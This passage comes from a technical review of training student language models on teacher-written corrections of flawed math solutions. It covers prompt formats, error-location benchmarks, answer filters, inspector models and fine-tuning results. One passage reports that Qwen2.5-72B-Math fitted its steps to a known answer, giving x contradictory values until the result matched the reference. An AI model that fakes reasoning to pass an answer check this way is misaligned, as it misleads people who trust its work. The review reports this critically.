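Step 4 of the tank solution shows why marking every error is awkward. The division is correct but uses the wrong rate, so one teacher might reasonably mark the step as an error and another might reasonably not. Their marks should agree more often on Step 3, because everything before it is right.

Yang and colleagues ask the teacher to mark every error it finds, but for training they keep only the first error and the correct steps before it. Asking for every error may still make the teacher read to the end of the solution. The other three formats mark one step, but only Shi and colleagues explicitly ask for the first error. An and colleagues ask for "the incorrect step", and *Student-Centered Distillation* asks for the exact step where the error occurred. With either wording, a teacher could reasonably choose a later error that looks more serious.

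Keeping only the first error can hide a second, unrelated one. Suppose the student had also divided wrongly in Step 4. A teacher that rewrites everything from Step 3 on would replace the bad division without mentioning it. In the two-prompt method, the student continues from the corrected step and may make the second error again. If it does, the teacher can correct that error separately.

A missing step is harder to place. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree that earns him $7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years pass before he starts earning money. He recovers the cost in 12 years (90 ÷ 7.5), so he makes his first profit in year 13. A student model already trained on corrections checked a solution that stopped too soon. It identified the division as the cause of the error, but wrote in the same place that the division was correct.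 Shi and colleagues include missing steps in their list of errors to look for, but the teacher still has to assign each one to a numbered step.

### Repairing the solution or solving the problem again

A local repair keeps the student's correct steps, so the student should have less unfamiliar reasoning to learn. The two-prompt format is the strictest because the teacher may write only one step. Shi and colleagues let the teacher rewrite the solution from the first error onward but require it to keep everything before that exactly as the student wrote it.

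Without such a rule, a teacher can end up writing a new solution instead of correcting the student's. When An and colleagues graded GPT-4's corrections by hand, they gave the top grade only if the new steps followed on from the student's earlier ones. One correction missed the top grade on a problem about Johnny, who walks dogs for four hours a day, five days a week. The student's Step 1 calculated 20 hours a week, but GPT-4's new Step 2 started again from 240 minutes a day. It reached the right answer of $1,500 without using the student's 20 hours.

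Keeping the correct steps is easier if the teacher also keeps the student's method. Zeng and colleagues tested this directly by giving six models flawed solutions with either a plain instruction to correct them or the same instruction plus one to preserve the original method. They measured how often the correction was right and what share of the original's correct steps it kept. The solutions came from ProcessBench, which has problems from school to olympiad level; MR-GSM8K, which has school word problems; and a new set of 158 solutions by high-school pupils. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the plain prompt first, then the figure for the prompt with the extra instruction.

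| Model | ProcessBench: right (%) | Steps kept (%) | MR-GSM8K: right (%) | Steps kept (%) | Pupils: right (%) | Steps kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 → 53.6 | 67.7 → 92.9 | 60.5 → 63.1 | 79.6 → 94.7 | 18.7 → 17.9 | 56.4 → 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 → 29.7 | 66.0 → 80.8 | 37.4 → 37.4 | 81.1 → 92.0 | 6.8 → 8.0 | 38.3 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.8 → 57.9 | 93.6 → 96.3 | 76.1 → 80.7 | 88.8 → 93.5 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 81.7 → 88.2 |
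| MuduoLLM | 52.0 → 56.8 | 30.3 → 84.0 | 21.4 → 71.9 | 25.4 → 86.4 | 17.1 → 19.8 | 28.3 → 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.3 → 41.0 | 29.2 → 78.5 | 52.6 → 72.5 | 46.7 → 91.3 | 10.4 → 11.3 | 27.6 → 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.4 → 61.6 | 82.1 → 92.5 | 78.7 → 82.2 | 91.0 → 96.4 | 26.5 → 27.2 | 69.4 → 82.1 |

The extra instruction raised the share of steps kept in all 18 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 13, stayed the same in one and fell in four. Two of the falls are small enough to be noise. The other two came from the largest models on ProcessBench, where Llama-3.1-70B lost more than seven points. ProcessBench has the harder problems of the two public sets. One possible reason for the losses is that a student's method sometimes cannot solve the problem, so a teacher that has to keep it cannot solve it either. The jump from 21.4% to 71.9% for MuduoLLM, a model built for education, looks too large to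 come from the choice of method, and the plain prompt may have failed to get complete solutions from it.

The extra instruction didn't make up for the model's lack of ability, and Qwen2.5-72B corrected only 27.2% of the pupils' solutions. Zeng and colleagues' own method uses the same model but searches through many possible continuations and scores them with a second, specially trained model. It corrected 40.1% of the solutions but kept a smaller share of the steps, 73.7% compared with 82.1%. Its prompt is even stricter, requiring the teacher to identify the pupil's method first and making it "forbidden to switch to a different solution method".

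These results describe only the corrections, since Zeng and colleagues didn't train students on them. Staying close to the student's solution isn't always better for training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B did worse after training on minimal repairs of every failure than after training on fresh solutions. A sensible prompt might therefore ask the teacher to keep the student's method unless it can't lead to the answer. None of the four formats includes this exception.

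### Keeping or dropping the explanation

The second prompt in *Student-Centered Distillation* directs the teacher's attention to the student's failure but includes the instruction "Don't ACT LIKE YOU'RE CORRECTING A MISTAKE". The new step replaces the flawed one, so a remark such as "the leak should have been subtracted" would refer to a step that is no longer there. The teacher uses its analysis of the error to write the new step but leaves that analysis out, and the finished solution reads as if the student had been right the first time. In a geometry example, the student had confused two angles of an isosceles triangle, and the teacher simply wrote that the two equal angles were both 22.5°.

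An and colleagues did train their student models on the explanations, which seems to have helped. When they removed one part of the correction at a time and retrained LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy dropped significantly without the explanation or without the corrected solution. Removing the number of the faulty step mattered less, probably because the other two parts already show where the error is. For commonsense questions, where the reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, they therefore stopped asking GPT-4 to mark the faulty step.

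The two approaches are compatible. An and colleagues' students read a flawed solution and learned to write its correction, so an explanation belonged in the text, whereas students in the two-prompt method learn to take the right step in the first place. The experiment also changed only the student's training data. Even if the student doesn't need the step number, a teacher may correct more carefully when it has to give one.

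### Giving examples, numbering steps and naming fields

Examples can show what is hard to put into instructions, such as how long an explanation should be. An and colleagues relied on examples and kept the instruction to one sentence. Yang and colleagues' prompt consists entirely of instructions. *Student-Centered Distillation* gives one example, in which a student divides 10 by 3 and rounds up to 4 when the question asks for the nearest integer. The text fields in its sample response contain only dots, so the example shows the layout and the step number but not what a good analysis looks like.

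Shi and colleagues combined handwritten examples with long instructions. They listed the kinds of error to look for, including wrong units, confused formulas and contradictory steps, and gave a sum whose correct answer is 15,145 but for which a student might write 15,585. Such a list may help a teacher that would otherwise check only the arithmetic. Examples that are too similar can mislead the teacher, which may then look for the same kind of error everywhere.

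Shi and colleagues asked a model to rephrase every solution as numbered steps while keeping its reasoning, including any errors. They discarded about 15% of the cases because the rephrasing had subtly changed the reasoning. For instance, if the rephrased tank solution said 12 − 3 in Step 3, the student's error would be gone before the solution reached the teacher. Yang and colleagues' teacher restates and corrects the solution in the same response, so the restatement can't be checked for such changes before the correction. The risk is smaller because they had already trained their students to write in tagged steps.

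Named fields are mainly for the program that handles the output. In the two-prompt method, the program needs the step number to cut the student's solution at the right place and restart from there. Fields also allow simple checks. For example, Shi and colleagues require the final answer to appear both in the corrected solution and in its own field, so a program can discard any response in which the two differ. The program can't verify that Step 3 was the first error.

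Tags may also affect what the student learns, but the only measurement used ordinary solutions. Yang and colleagues trained three students on solutions to the same 100,000 problems, with or without XML tags. The tags raised accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.0 points. This difference is small enough that researchers can reasonably choose whichever format their programs parse most reliably.

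## How often the teacher is right, and how bad corrections are filtered out

To write a good correction, the teacher has to find the first error and repair the solution from there. The answer filter tests only the repair, not the marked step or its explanation, which distinguish a correction trace from a fresh solution.

### Early tests of error finding

In 2023, language models were poor at finding errors and better at fixing an error once they knew where it was. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2. The solutions cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, arithmetic with several operations, and closing brackets in the right order. They chose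 these puzzles because errors in them are clear-cut and need no expertise to spot.

The sample for each of the first four puzzles had 255 solutions with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. At least three people read each solution and stopped at the first wrong step, so nobody had to judge a step that depended on an earlier mistake. The readers agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.979 on every puzzle. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket puzzle.

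Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right overall, while GPT-3.5-Turbo never got above 15%. Results depended heavily on the prompt and the task. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it scored 90.7% on the swapped objects but only 10.3% on logical deduction. The models also found errors in solutions that had none, and did so more often when a prompt required more separate judgements. A teacher that examines every step therefore risks correcting solutions that were already right.

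To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first error in its own solutions. The model deleted the faulty step, tried up to eight times to write a different one, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted at a random step. Most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, but PaLM 2 had no explanation of the error and no help from a stronger model, so a teacher should do better.

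Restarting also spoiled some right answers, up to 11% of them on one puzzle. By simulating error finders of different quality, Tyen and colleagues estimated that on most puzzles, restarting fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones once the finder is right about 60% to 70% of the time, a level GPT-4 did not reach. The risk is smaller for correction traces, because the teacher mostly receives solutions that have already failed the answer check.

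### Finding the error with the reference solution in view

A teacher that can see a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem, so it should be able to find the error by comparing the flawed solution with the reference. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, using 1,002 flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and 2,077 to MATH problems. Humans had labeled the first error in each.

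Six models tried to locate the first error in each flawed solution under three conditions. In the first, they had only the problem and the flawed solution. In the second, they also had the reference solution. In the third, each model first used the reference to correct the flawed solution, changing only what was wrong, and then compared the flawed solution with this corrected version instead of the reference. The table gives the percentage of first errors each model located exactly. Random guessing would score 18.3% on the GSM8K problems and 9.5% on the MATH problems.

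| Model | GSM8K: no reference | GSM8K: reference | GSM8K: corrected version | MATH: no reference | MATH: reference | MATH: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
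| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

The reference solution helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the best results still missed about a third of the errors in the GSM8K problems and half of those in the MATH problems. One difficulty is that a reference solution often takes a different route. In an example from Srivatsa and colleagues, the flawed solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference takes three steps without one. The two share almost no intermediate results. A corrected version of the student's own solution follows the same route up to the error, which makes the first difference easier to see.

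The scores probably understate what these models could do. The prompt required them to write only the step number, which left no room to reason first. Many of the wrong guesses were also close, and on the GSM8K problems about half were one step away from the error.

Srivatsa and colleagues also checked 90 of the corrected versions by hand, 15 from each model. For five of the six models, at least 93% were right at every step and in the final answer. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 93% of its sample correctly but located the first error in only about 64% of the GSM8K solutions, even with a reference. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show that a correct rewritten solution is poor evidence that the model found the original error.

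Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, was the exception, with only 70% of its corrected versions right. In one case, it copied the student's first error into its correction, then gave *x* several contradictory values in later steps until the final answer matched the reference. The same model could solve this problem on its own, including the step the student had got wrong. It apparently worked towards the known answer.

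Qwen2.5-72B-Math also solved 87% of the MATH problems from scratch, more than any of the other five models. In general, whether a model could solve a problem barely predicted whether it could find the error in someone else's solution. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

### What newer models can do

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. The usual test for newer ones is ProcessBench, in which a model has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact first error, and $b$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

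$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This mean is low whenever either number is low, so a model can't do well by accepting everything or by finding fault with everything.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini. Both are OpenAI models from 2024, but o1-mini reasons at length before it answers. On the GSM8K part of the test, o1-mini found the exact first error in 88.9% of the flawed solutions and accepted 97.9% of the correct ones. A good reasoning model had therefore largely overcome the weakness of 2023 on school word problems within about a year.

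Small models are still worse than larger ones at finding errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B on flawed solutions from ProcessBench. The models found the first error in about half of the solutions to GSM8K problems and a third of those to the hardest olympiad problems. Special training helps. A 14-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained for the task scores 75.8, well above GPT-4o.

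Scores have fallen again on harder tests. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which call for a proof and so have no final answer to compare. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two tests, covering 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. Their score is the share of proofs for which the model gives the right verdict, including the step number if the proof is flawed.

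| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | GPT-4o | 61.9 (F1) |
| ProcessBench | o1-mini | 87.9 (F1) |
| Hard2Verify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 (F1) |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 69.7 (F1) |
| Olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 | 72.3% exact |
| University proofs | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% exact |

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so today's best scores are probably higher.

A model that grades easier problems well may grade harder ones poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained specifically to grade steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that weak models fail on Hard2Verify because they accept nearly every step. In the extreme case of Llama-3.3-70B, an F1 of 2.5 and an average accuracy of 49.4% on flawed and correct solutions imply that the model accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the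 flawed ones. Such a model would seldom find anything to correct if it were used as a teacher for olympiad proofs.

### Where careful graders can differ

Some of the remaining disagreement between models and human labels may come from the labels, because the first error isn't always well defined. In one BIG-Bench Mistake solution, PaLM 2 sorted the words *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* alphabetically. It correctly put *credulity* first and *hypochlorite* second, and left the two words beginning with p for later. In its fourth step, after comparing the second letters of those two words, it gave the order as *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa*, omitting *hypochlorite*. Its fifth step gave all four words in the right order.

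The official label puts the first error in the fourth step because *hypochlorite* is missing. Everything in that step is true, and the omission did no harm. A grader who requires each step to be complete would mark that step as an error, while one who looks only for false statements would find no error in the solution.

Published definitions differ in a similar way. Wang and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and reject any step that contains a mistake or depends on an earlier one. The difference matters for a proof in *LemmaBench* (2026). Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every step, but GPT-5 rejected Step 3 over an unjustified claim that the proof never uses, while acknowledging that the main argument was correct. *LemmaBench* calls the rejection unwarranted, and Wang and colleagues'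 definition supports that view, but a grader following the stricter rule could reasonably agree with GPT-5.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has an error category for proofs that credit a correct result to the wrong earlier step, as when Step 5 cites Step 4 for an equality established in Steps 2 and 3. Such errors are rare, accounting for 1 of 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5 and 8 of 177 by a smaller model.

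Reasoning models pose a more common difficulty because they often try an idea, notice that it fails and go back. Zhang and colleagues tested a grader that could read a solution only up to the step it was judging. It located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6%. When the grader could also read the later steps, it chose the wrong step in only 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped treating these abandoned attempts as errors. A teacher should therefore read the whole solution before marking anything, so that it doesn't correct an idea the student has already abandoned.

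Ambiguity explains little of the error on simple problems. The human readers of BIG-Bench Mistake agreed almost perfectly, so GPT-4's score of 52.9% reflected a real weakness. One-step disagreements between graders may also have little effect on training, since Zhu and colleagues lost little accuracy when they shifted the boundary by one step in some of their traces.

### How good the repairs are

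The fullest ratings of complete corrections come from An and colleagues. They read 50 corrections that GPT-4 had written for LLaMA-2-70B's flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and sorted them into three grades:

| Grade | Right step marked, with a reasonable explanation? | Does the new part follow on from the student's earlier steps? | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Good | Yes | With minor breaks | 11 |
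| Poor | No | Not considered | 4 |

GPT-4 therefore gave an acceptable diagnosis in 46 of 50 cases, or 92%, whereas nearly half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20 corrections were poor.

These ratings come from favourable conditions, since GPT-4 could solve most GSM8K problems itself. On MATH, GPT-4's corrections reached the right answer for only 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's flawed solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 8.0% of its own. An and colleagues attribute the gap to the harder problems, which GPT-4 fails to solve.

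Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose GPT-4 can correct 60% of flawed solutions to easy problems and 5% of those to hard ones, regardless of which model wrote them. If 60% of a weak model's failures are on easy problems, GPT-4 will correct 38% of them. If only 5% of its own failures are on easy problems, it will correct about 8%. These percentages are invented, but they reproduce the highest and lowest observed rates without assuming that GPT-4 is worse at correcting its own errors. Comparing correction rates for the three models' failures at the same level of difficulty would show whether that is also true.

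### What the answer filter lets through

The answer filter is the check that takes the least work, and the only one An and colleagues used on their training corrections. It removes most failed repairs but can let a wrong diagnosis through, as with the correction about Tom's photos, one of the four poor ones. If 8% of the 12,523 corrections for GSM8K had similar faults, An and colleagues trained their students on about 1,000 bad diagnoses.

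The filter is more likely to catch a mark placed after the student's first error than one placed before it. In the tank problem, the first error was in Step 3, where the student added the leak to the pump. A teacher that wrongly marks Step 2 and rewrites everything from there will also replace Step 3, so it can easily reach the right answer of 20 minutes. A teacher that marks Step 4 leaves the wrong rate of 15 litres a minute in place. If it continues with that rate, it gets 12 minutes and the filter removes the correction. The correction passes only if the teacher switches to 9 litres a minute without explanation, which contradicts the step before.

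Marks that come too early are therefore more likely to pass the filter than marks that come too late. The random restarts by Tyen and colleagues support this, since restarting at an arbitrary place sometimes led to a right answer. Whether early or late marks are more common depends on the error. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tended to locate a misreading of the question much later than it occurred, but a missing or extra quantity slightly too early. The forgotten jar of marbles is a missing quantity, so the filter may be least reliable for such errors.

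Late marks are harder to catch when the teacher knows the answer. The contradictory solution by Qwen2.5-72B-Math would have passed because the model had adjusted its later steps to reach the right number.

A right answer is also weaker evidence of a good correction when the problems are hard. Suppose that one failed correction in 20 reaches the right answer by chance. If the teacher properly corrects 350 of 1,000 flawed solutions, about 33 of the 650 failures will pass the filter and make up 9% of the corrections kept. If it properly corrects only 40, 48 of the 960 failures will pass and make up more than half. The one-in-20 rate is assumed, but at any fixed rate the share of bad corrections rises as the teacher succeeds less often. The 217 corrections that GPT-4 wrote for its own MATH solutions may well include a larger share of bad ones than its corrections for LLaMA-2-70B.

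Lucky answers are even more common with multiple-choice questions. An and colleagues also collected 7,241 corrections for commonsense questions with five options. The student's wrong answer rules out one option, so a teacher that guesses at random among the other four will be right a quarter of the time.

Finally, the known answer may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the error cases its experts examined. When the known answer is wrong, the filter discards good corrections and keeps those that reproduce the mistake.

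### Having a second model check the correction

Yang and colleagues added a second model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which they call an inspector. It compared each correction with the problem and the reference solution, and sent any part it found faulty back to the teacher for revision, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of correct traces for three teachers, before and after inspection. GaoKao refers to problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

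| Teacher | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 100 | 92.4 → 98.8 | 89.6 → 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 91.3 → 97.5 |
| o1-mini | 100 → 100 | 98.2 → 99.6 | 94.8 → 98.7 |

For GPT-4o-mini on MATH, inspection reduced incorrect traces from 76 to 12 per 1,000. Even the best teacher's traces improved slightly. The answer filter only discards faulty corrections, but the inspector can also repair them, which should help keep hard problems in the training set.

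However, the figures look too high to measure how well the teacher diagnoses errors. Yang and colleagues report them without defining a correct trace. GPT-4o reaches 94.4% on MATH even before inspection, yet in the experiments by Srivatsa and colleagues it located only 43.7% of first errors in MATH solutions, even when given the reference. The two studies' different solutions and prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. "Correct" probably refers mainly to the repaired solution. Yang and colleagues also used o1-preview, the inspector, as the judge in a later test of their students' corrections. If it judged these traces too, it was grading the results of its own advice.

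An inspector can miss a wrong diagnosis for the same reasons the teacher made it. Both models rely on the same reference solution, so neither is likely to detect a mistake in it. Two models from one company may also share weaknesses. A correct final answer can also mislead the inspector, because some model judges respond mostly to the answer and detect few errors in the reasoning.

A model can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured how well models judge whether a proof is valid. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% when only the verdict counted, but 71% when it also had to give a correct detailed explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 98% to 93%. An inspector whose explanations are much less reliable than its verdicts could reject a bad correction for the wrong reason and lead the teacher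 to revise a sound step.

A stricter design would have the second model locate the first error without seeing the teacher's diagnosis, and would keep only traces on which the two models agree. Suppose each model finds the right step 89% of the time, as o1-mini did on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right in 79% of cases and both wrong in about 1%, so at most 1.5% of the kept traces would have the wrong step. About a fifth of the traces would be discarded. In practice, models tend to be misled by the same steps, so more bad traces would pass the filter.

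Formal proof checking gives a more independent test. Wang and colleagues split each step of a proof into smaller moves and pick out the suspicious ones. A language model states what must be true for each move to be valid and translates the statement into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The result counts only if a separate check confirms that the translation kept the original assumptions and conclusion. Otherwise, Lean might confirm an easier statement than the one in the proof. With this evidence, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad proofs and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university proofs.

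Formal checking suits proofs better than word problems. In the marbles solution, the arithmetic in 160 + 20 = 180 is correct, but the sum leaves out a jar. A formal check can catch that error only if the formal translation correctly states what the total should include.

### Checking by hand

People can judge the diagnosis directly, but only for a small sample. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert work for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. School problems take much less time, but reading tens of thousands of corrections would still take many hours.

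Checking a sample of corrections gives a rough estimate of how many are bad, but it doesn't remove the bad ones from the rest. A small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. Four poor corrections in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 19%, or between about 280 and 2,400 bad diagnoses among the 12,523 GSM8K corrections. Even finding no poor corrections in a sample of 50 wouldn't rule out a rate of 5%.

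The result also depends on who reads the sample and what they count as a fault. Srivatsa and colleagues had a second person independently rate 30 of their 90 corrected solutions. The two raters agreed closely on correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They judged only the rewritten solutions, so their ratings don't measure how often the models had recognised the error.

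Zhu and colleagues did manually check whether the teacher located errors correctly. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, is far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, but it marked the boundary correctly in 44 of 50 traces, slightly fewer than the 46 of 50 diagnoses that An and colleagues judged acceptable. However, Zhu and colleagues used harder problems, and two samples of 50 are too small to show whether teachers have become better at this part of the task.

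## Fine-tuning a student on corrections

A correction that has passed the filter can become several different training examples. Only the target carries loss, so what the student practises depends on which part of the trace goes into the prompt and which into the target. The marbles trace can be used in three ways:

| Target | Prompt, which carries no loss | Text the student learns to write | What the student does in a test |
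|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The problem and the flawed solution | "Step 3", the explanation about the missing jar, and the new Steps 3 and 4 | Solves the problem from scratch and writes no correction |
| Recovery text | The problem | Steps 1 and 2, the wrong total of 180, a remark such as "Wait, that leaves out the first jar", and the new ending | Solves the problem and may stop to repair a step |
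| Corrected solution | The problem | Steps 1 and 2, then the new Steps 3 and 4 | Solves the problem from scratch |

A student trained on corrected solutions does the same task in training as in testing, but its training text leaves out the error. That text differs from a fresh solution mainly in who wrote the first steps.

Recovery texts have a drawback of their own, because the error is part of the target. Let $x$ be the problem, $p$ the correct prefix, $e$ the wrong step and $r$ the recovery. The full loss is

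$$-\log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, p, e).$$

Lowering the middle term makes the student more likely to write 180. In *Small Language Model Can Self-correct*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore compute no loss on the wrong answer and train only on the check and corrected answer that follow it. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the same idea to solutions that break off after an error. Both keep only the last term, so the student has the error in its context but isn't trained to produce it.

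*Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes "mistake tuning", which computes the loss on entire wrong solutions and includes no corrections. A label before each solution marks it as correct or incorrect, which is meant to keep the student from confusing the two.

Fine-tuning on recovery texts, which contain errors and their corrections, can make a model more likely to correct its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot", the tendency of models to leave errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Fine-tuning on recovery texts reduced this blind spot by 76%. A comparison run suggested that much of the reduction came from the error-correction content, although the solutions in that run still ruled out wrong options one by one, which somewhat resembles correction.

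### Adding corrections to ordinary solutions

An and colleagues fine-tuned each of five students once on ordinary solutions alone and once on a mixture that also taught it to write corrections. For GSM8K, the ordinary solutions were the 7,473 that come with the training problems and another 24,948 by GPT-4, and the mixture added 12,523 corrections. For MATH, they added 6,306 corrections to 20,009 ordinary solutions, and for the commonsense questions, they added 7,241 corrections to 10,536 ordinary solutions. The baseline students, trained only on ordinary solutions, had therefore also learned from a large amount of GPT-4's text.

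The table gives accuracy in percent after training on ordinary solutions, then after training on the mixture. SVAMP and ASDiv are two more sets of school word problems, and the students tested on them were trained on the GSM8K data.

| Student | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP | ASDiv | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 → 83.5 | 23.6 → 25.0 | 80.3 → 81.6 | 80.7 → 82.2 | 84.2 → 85.3 |
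| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 → 77.9 | 19.7 → 20.8 | 71.9 → 72.8 | 77.4 → 77.7 | 83.1 → 84.0 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 → 71.7 | 19.1 → 20.4 | 67.4 → 72.0 | 73.9 → 74.4 | 78.1 → 80.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 → 65.7 | 12.2 → 12.6 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 67.8 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 81.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 → 54.1 | 8.7 → 9.4 | 53.0 → 54.1 | 63.8 → 65.5 | 76.9 → 78.8 |

Most of these gains are small. The 2.1-point gain for LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K amounts to 28 more correct answers out of 1,319, which could be luck in a single comparison. But luck is unlikely to explain gains in all 25 comparisons.

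The absolute scores are somewhat inflated because An and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the student, every 100 training steps, tested all 20, and reported the best. This raises the scores for both kinds of training, so it doesn't necessarily distort the difference between them. Averaging the best three checkpoints gives LLaMA-2-70B almost the same gain on GSM8K, from 81.3% to 83.4%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a single lucky checkpoint, but the three were still chosen by their test scores.

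Both kinds of training ran for 2,000 steps of 96 examples, so the students trained on the mixture didn't train for longer. They saw each ordinary solution for GSM8K about four times instead of six. However, they saw 45,000 different texts instead of 32,000, and this variety alone could have helped.

### Taking away the advantage of extra text

An and colleagues ran two comparisons on GSM8K with equal numbers of examples. In the smaller one, they removed 13,000 ordinary solutions from the mixture, leaving 32,000 examples. In the larger one, they added the corrected solution from every correction to the baseline as an ordinary solution, bringing it to 45,000 examples. The larger comparison is more informative because both students learn from the same problems and corrected solutions, but only one is also given the flawed solutions and trained to write the explanations.

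Corrections still gave better results for four of the five students. The exception was LLaMA-2-7B, whose gain of 1.5 points in the main experiment may therefore have come from the extra text. An and colleagues conclude that stronger students learn more from corrections. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one small model.

Corrections are also longer than solutions. With 45,000 examples each, the mixture had 5.8 million target tokens and the baseline 5.4 million. An and colleagues closed this gap with more GPT-4 solutions:

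| Student | Ordinary solutions, 32,000 examples | Ordinary solutions, 5.8 million tokens | Mixture, 5.8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9% | 64.2% | 65.7% |

Extra solutions account for 0.7 of the 2.1 points gained by the larger student and 1.3 of the 2.8 gained by the smaller one. Adding another million tokens of ordinary solutions barely helped, raising LLaMA-2-70B from 82.1% to 82.2%. The token count excludes the flawed solutions, which the student reads in the prompt.

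An and colleagues suggest that training on corrections may help a student solve problems by teaching it to tell good solutions from bad ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, for flawed solutions and their corrected versions. The gap was wider in students trained on corrections. However, they measured it on the correction data itself, and these students had already been trained to write the repaired steps. Flawed solutions to new problems would have made a better test.

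A student can get better at predicting corrections without reliably recovering from errors, as happened in a pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026).

### Which part of the correction matters

When An and colleagues removed parts of the correction, the step number mattered less to LLaMA-2-70B's performance than the explanation or the corrected solution. The drop without the explanation suggests that a diagnosis helps, but the student also lost several sentences of GPT-4's reasoning about the problem, which could explain the drop instead. Replacing the explanation with an equally long GPT-4 text that didn't mention the error would separate these two causes. Removing the corrected solution is even weaker evidence about corrections in particular, because it leaves the student with criticism and no worked answer.

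The training method also limits how much a student gains. An and colleagues normally used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On the original MATH problems, this worked about as well as training all the weights. After GPT-4 had written thousands of new problems, full training improved much more than QLoRA and produced the 29.3% on MATH. Experiments that use only QLoRA may therefore underestimate how much a student can gain from a large set of corrections.

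### Writing the error and the recovery together

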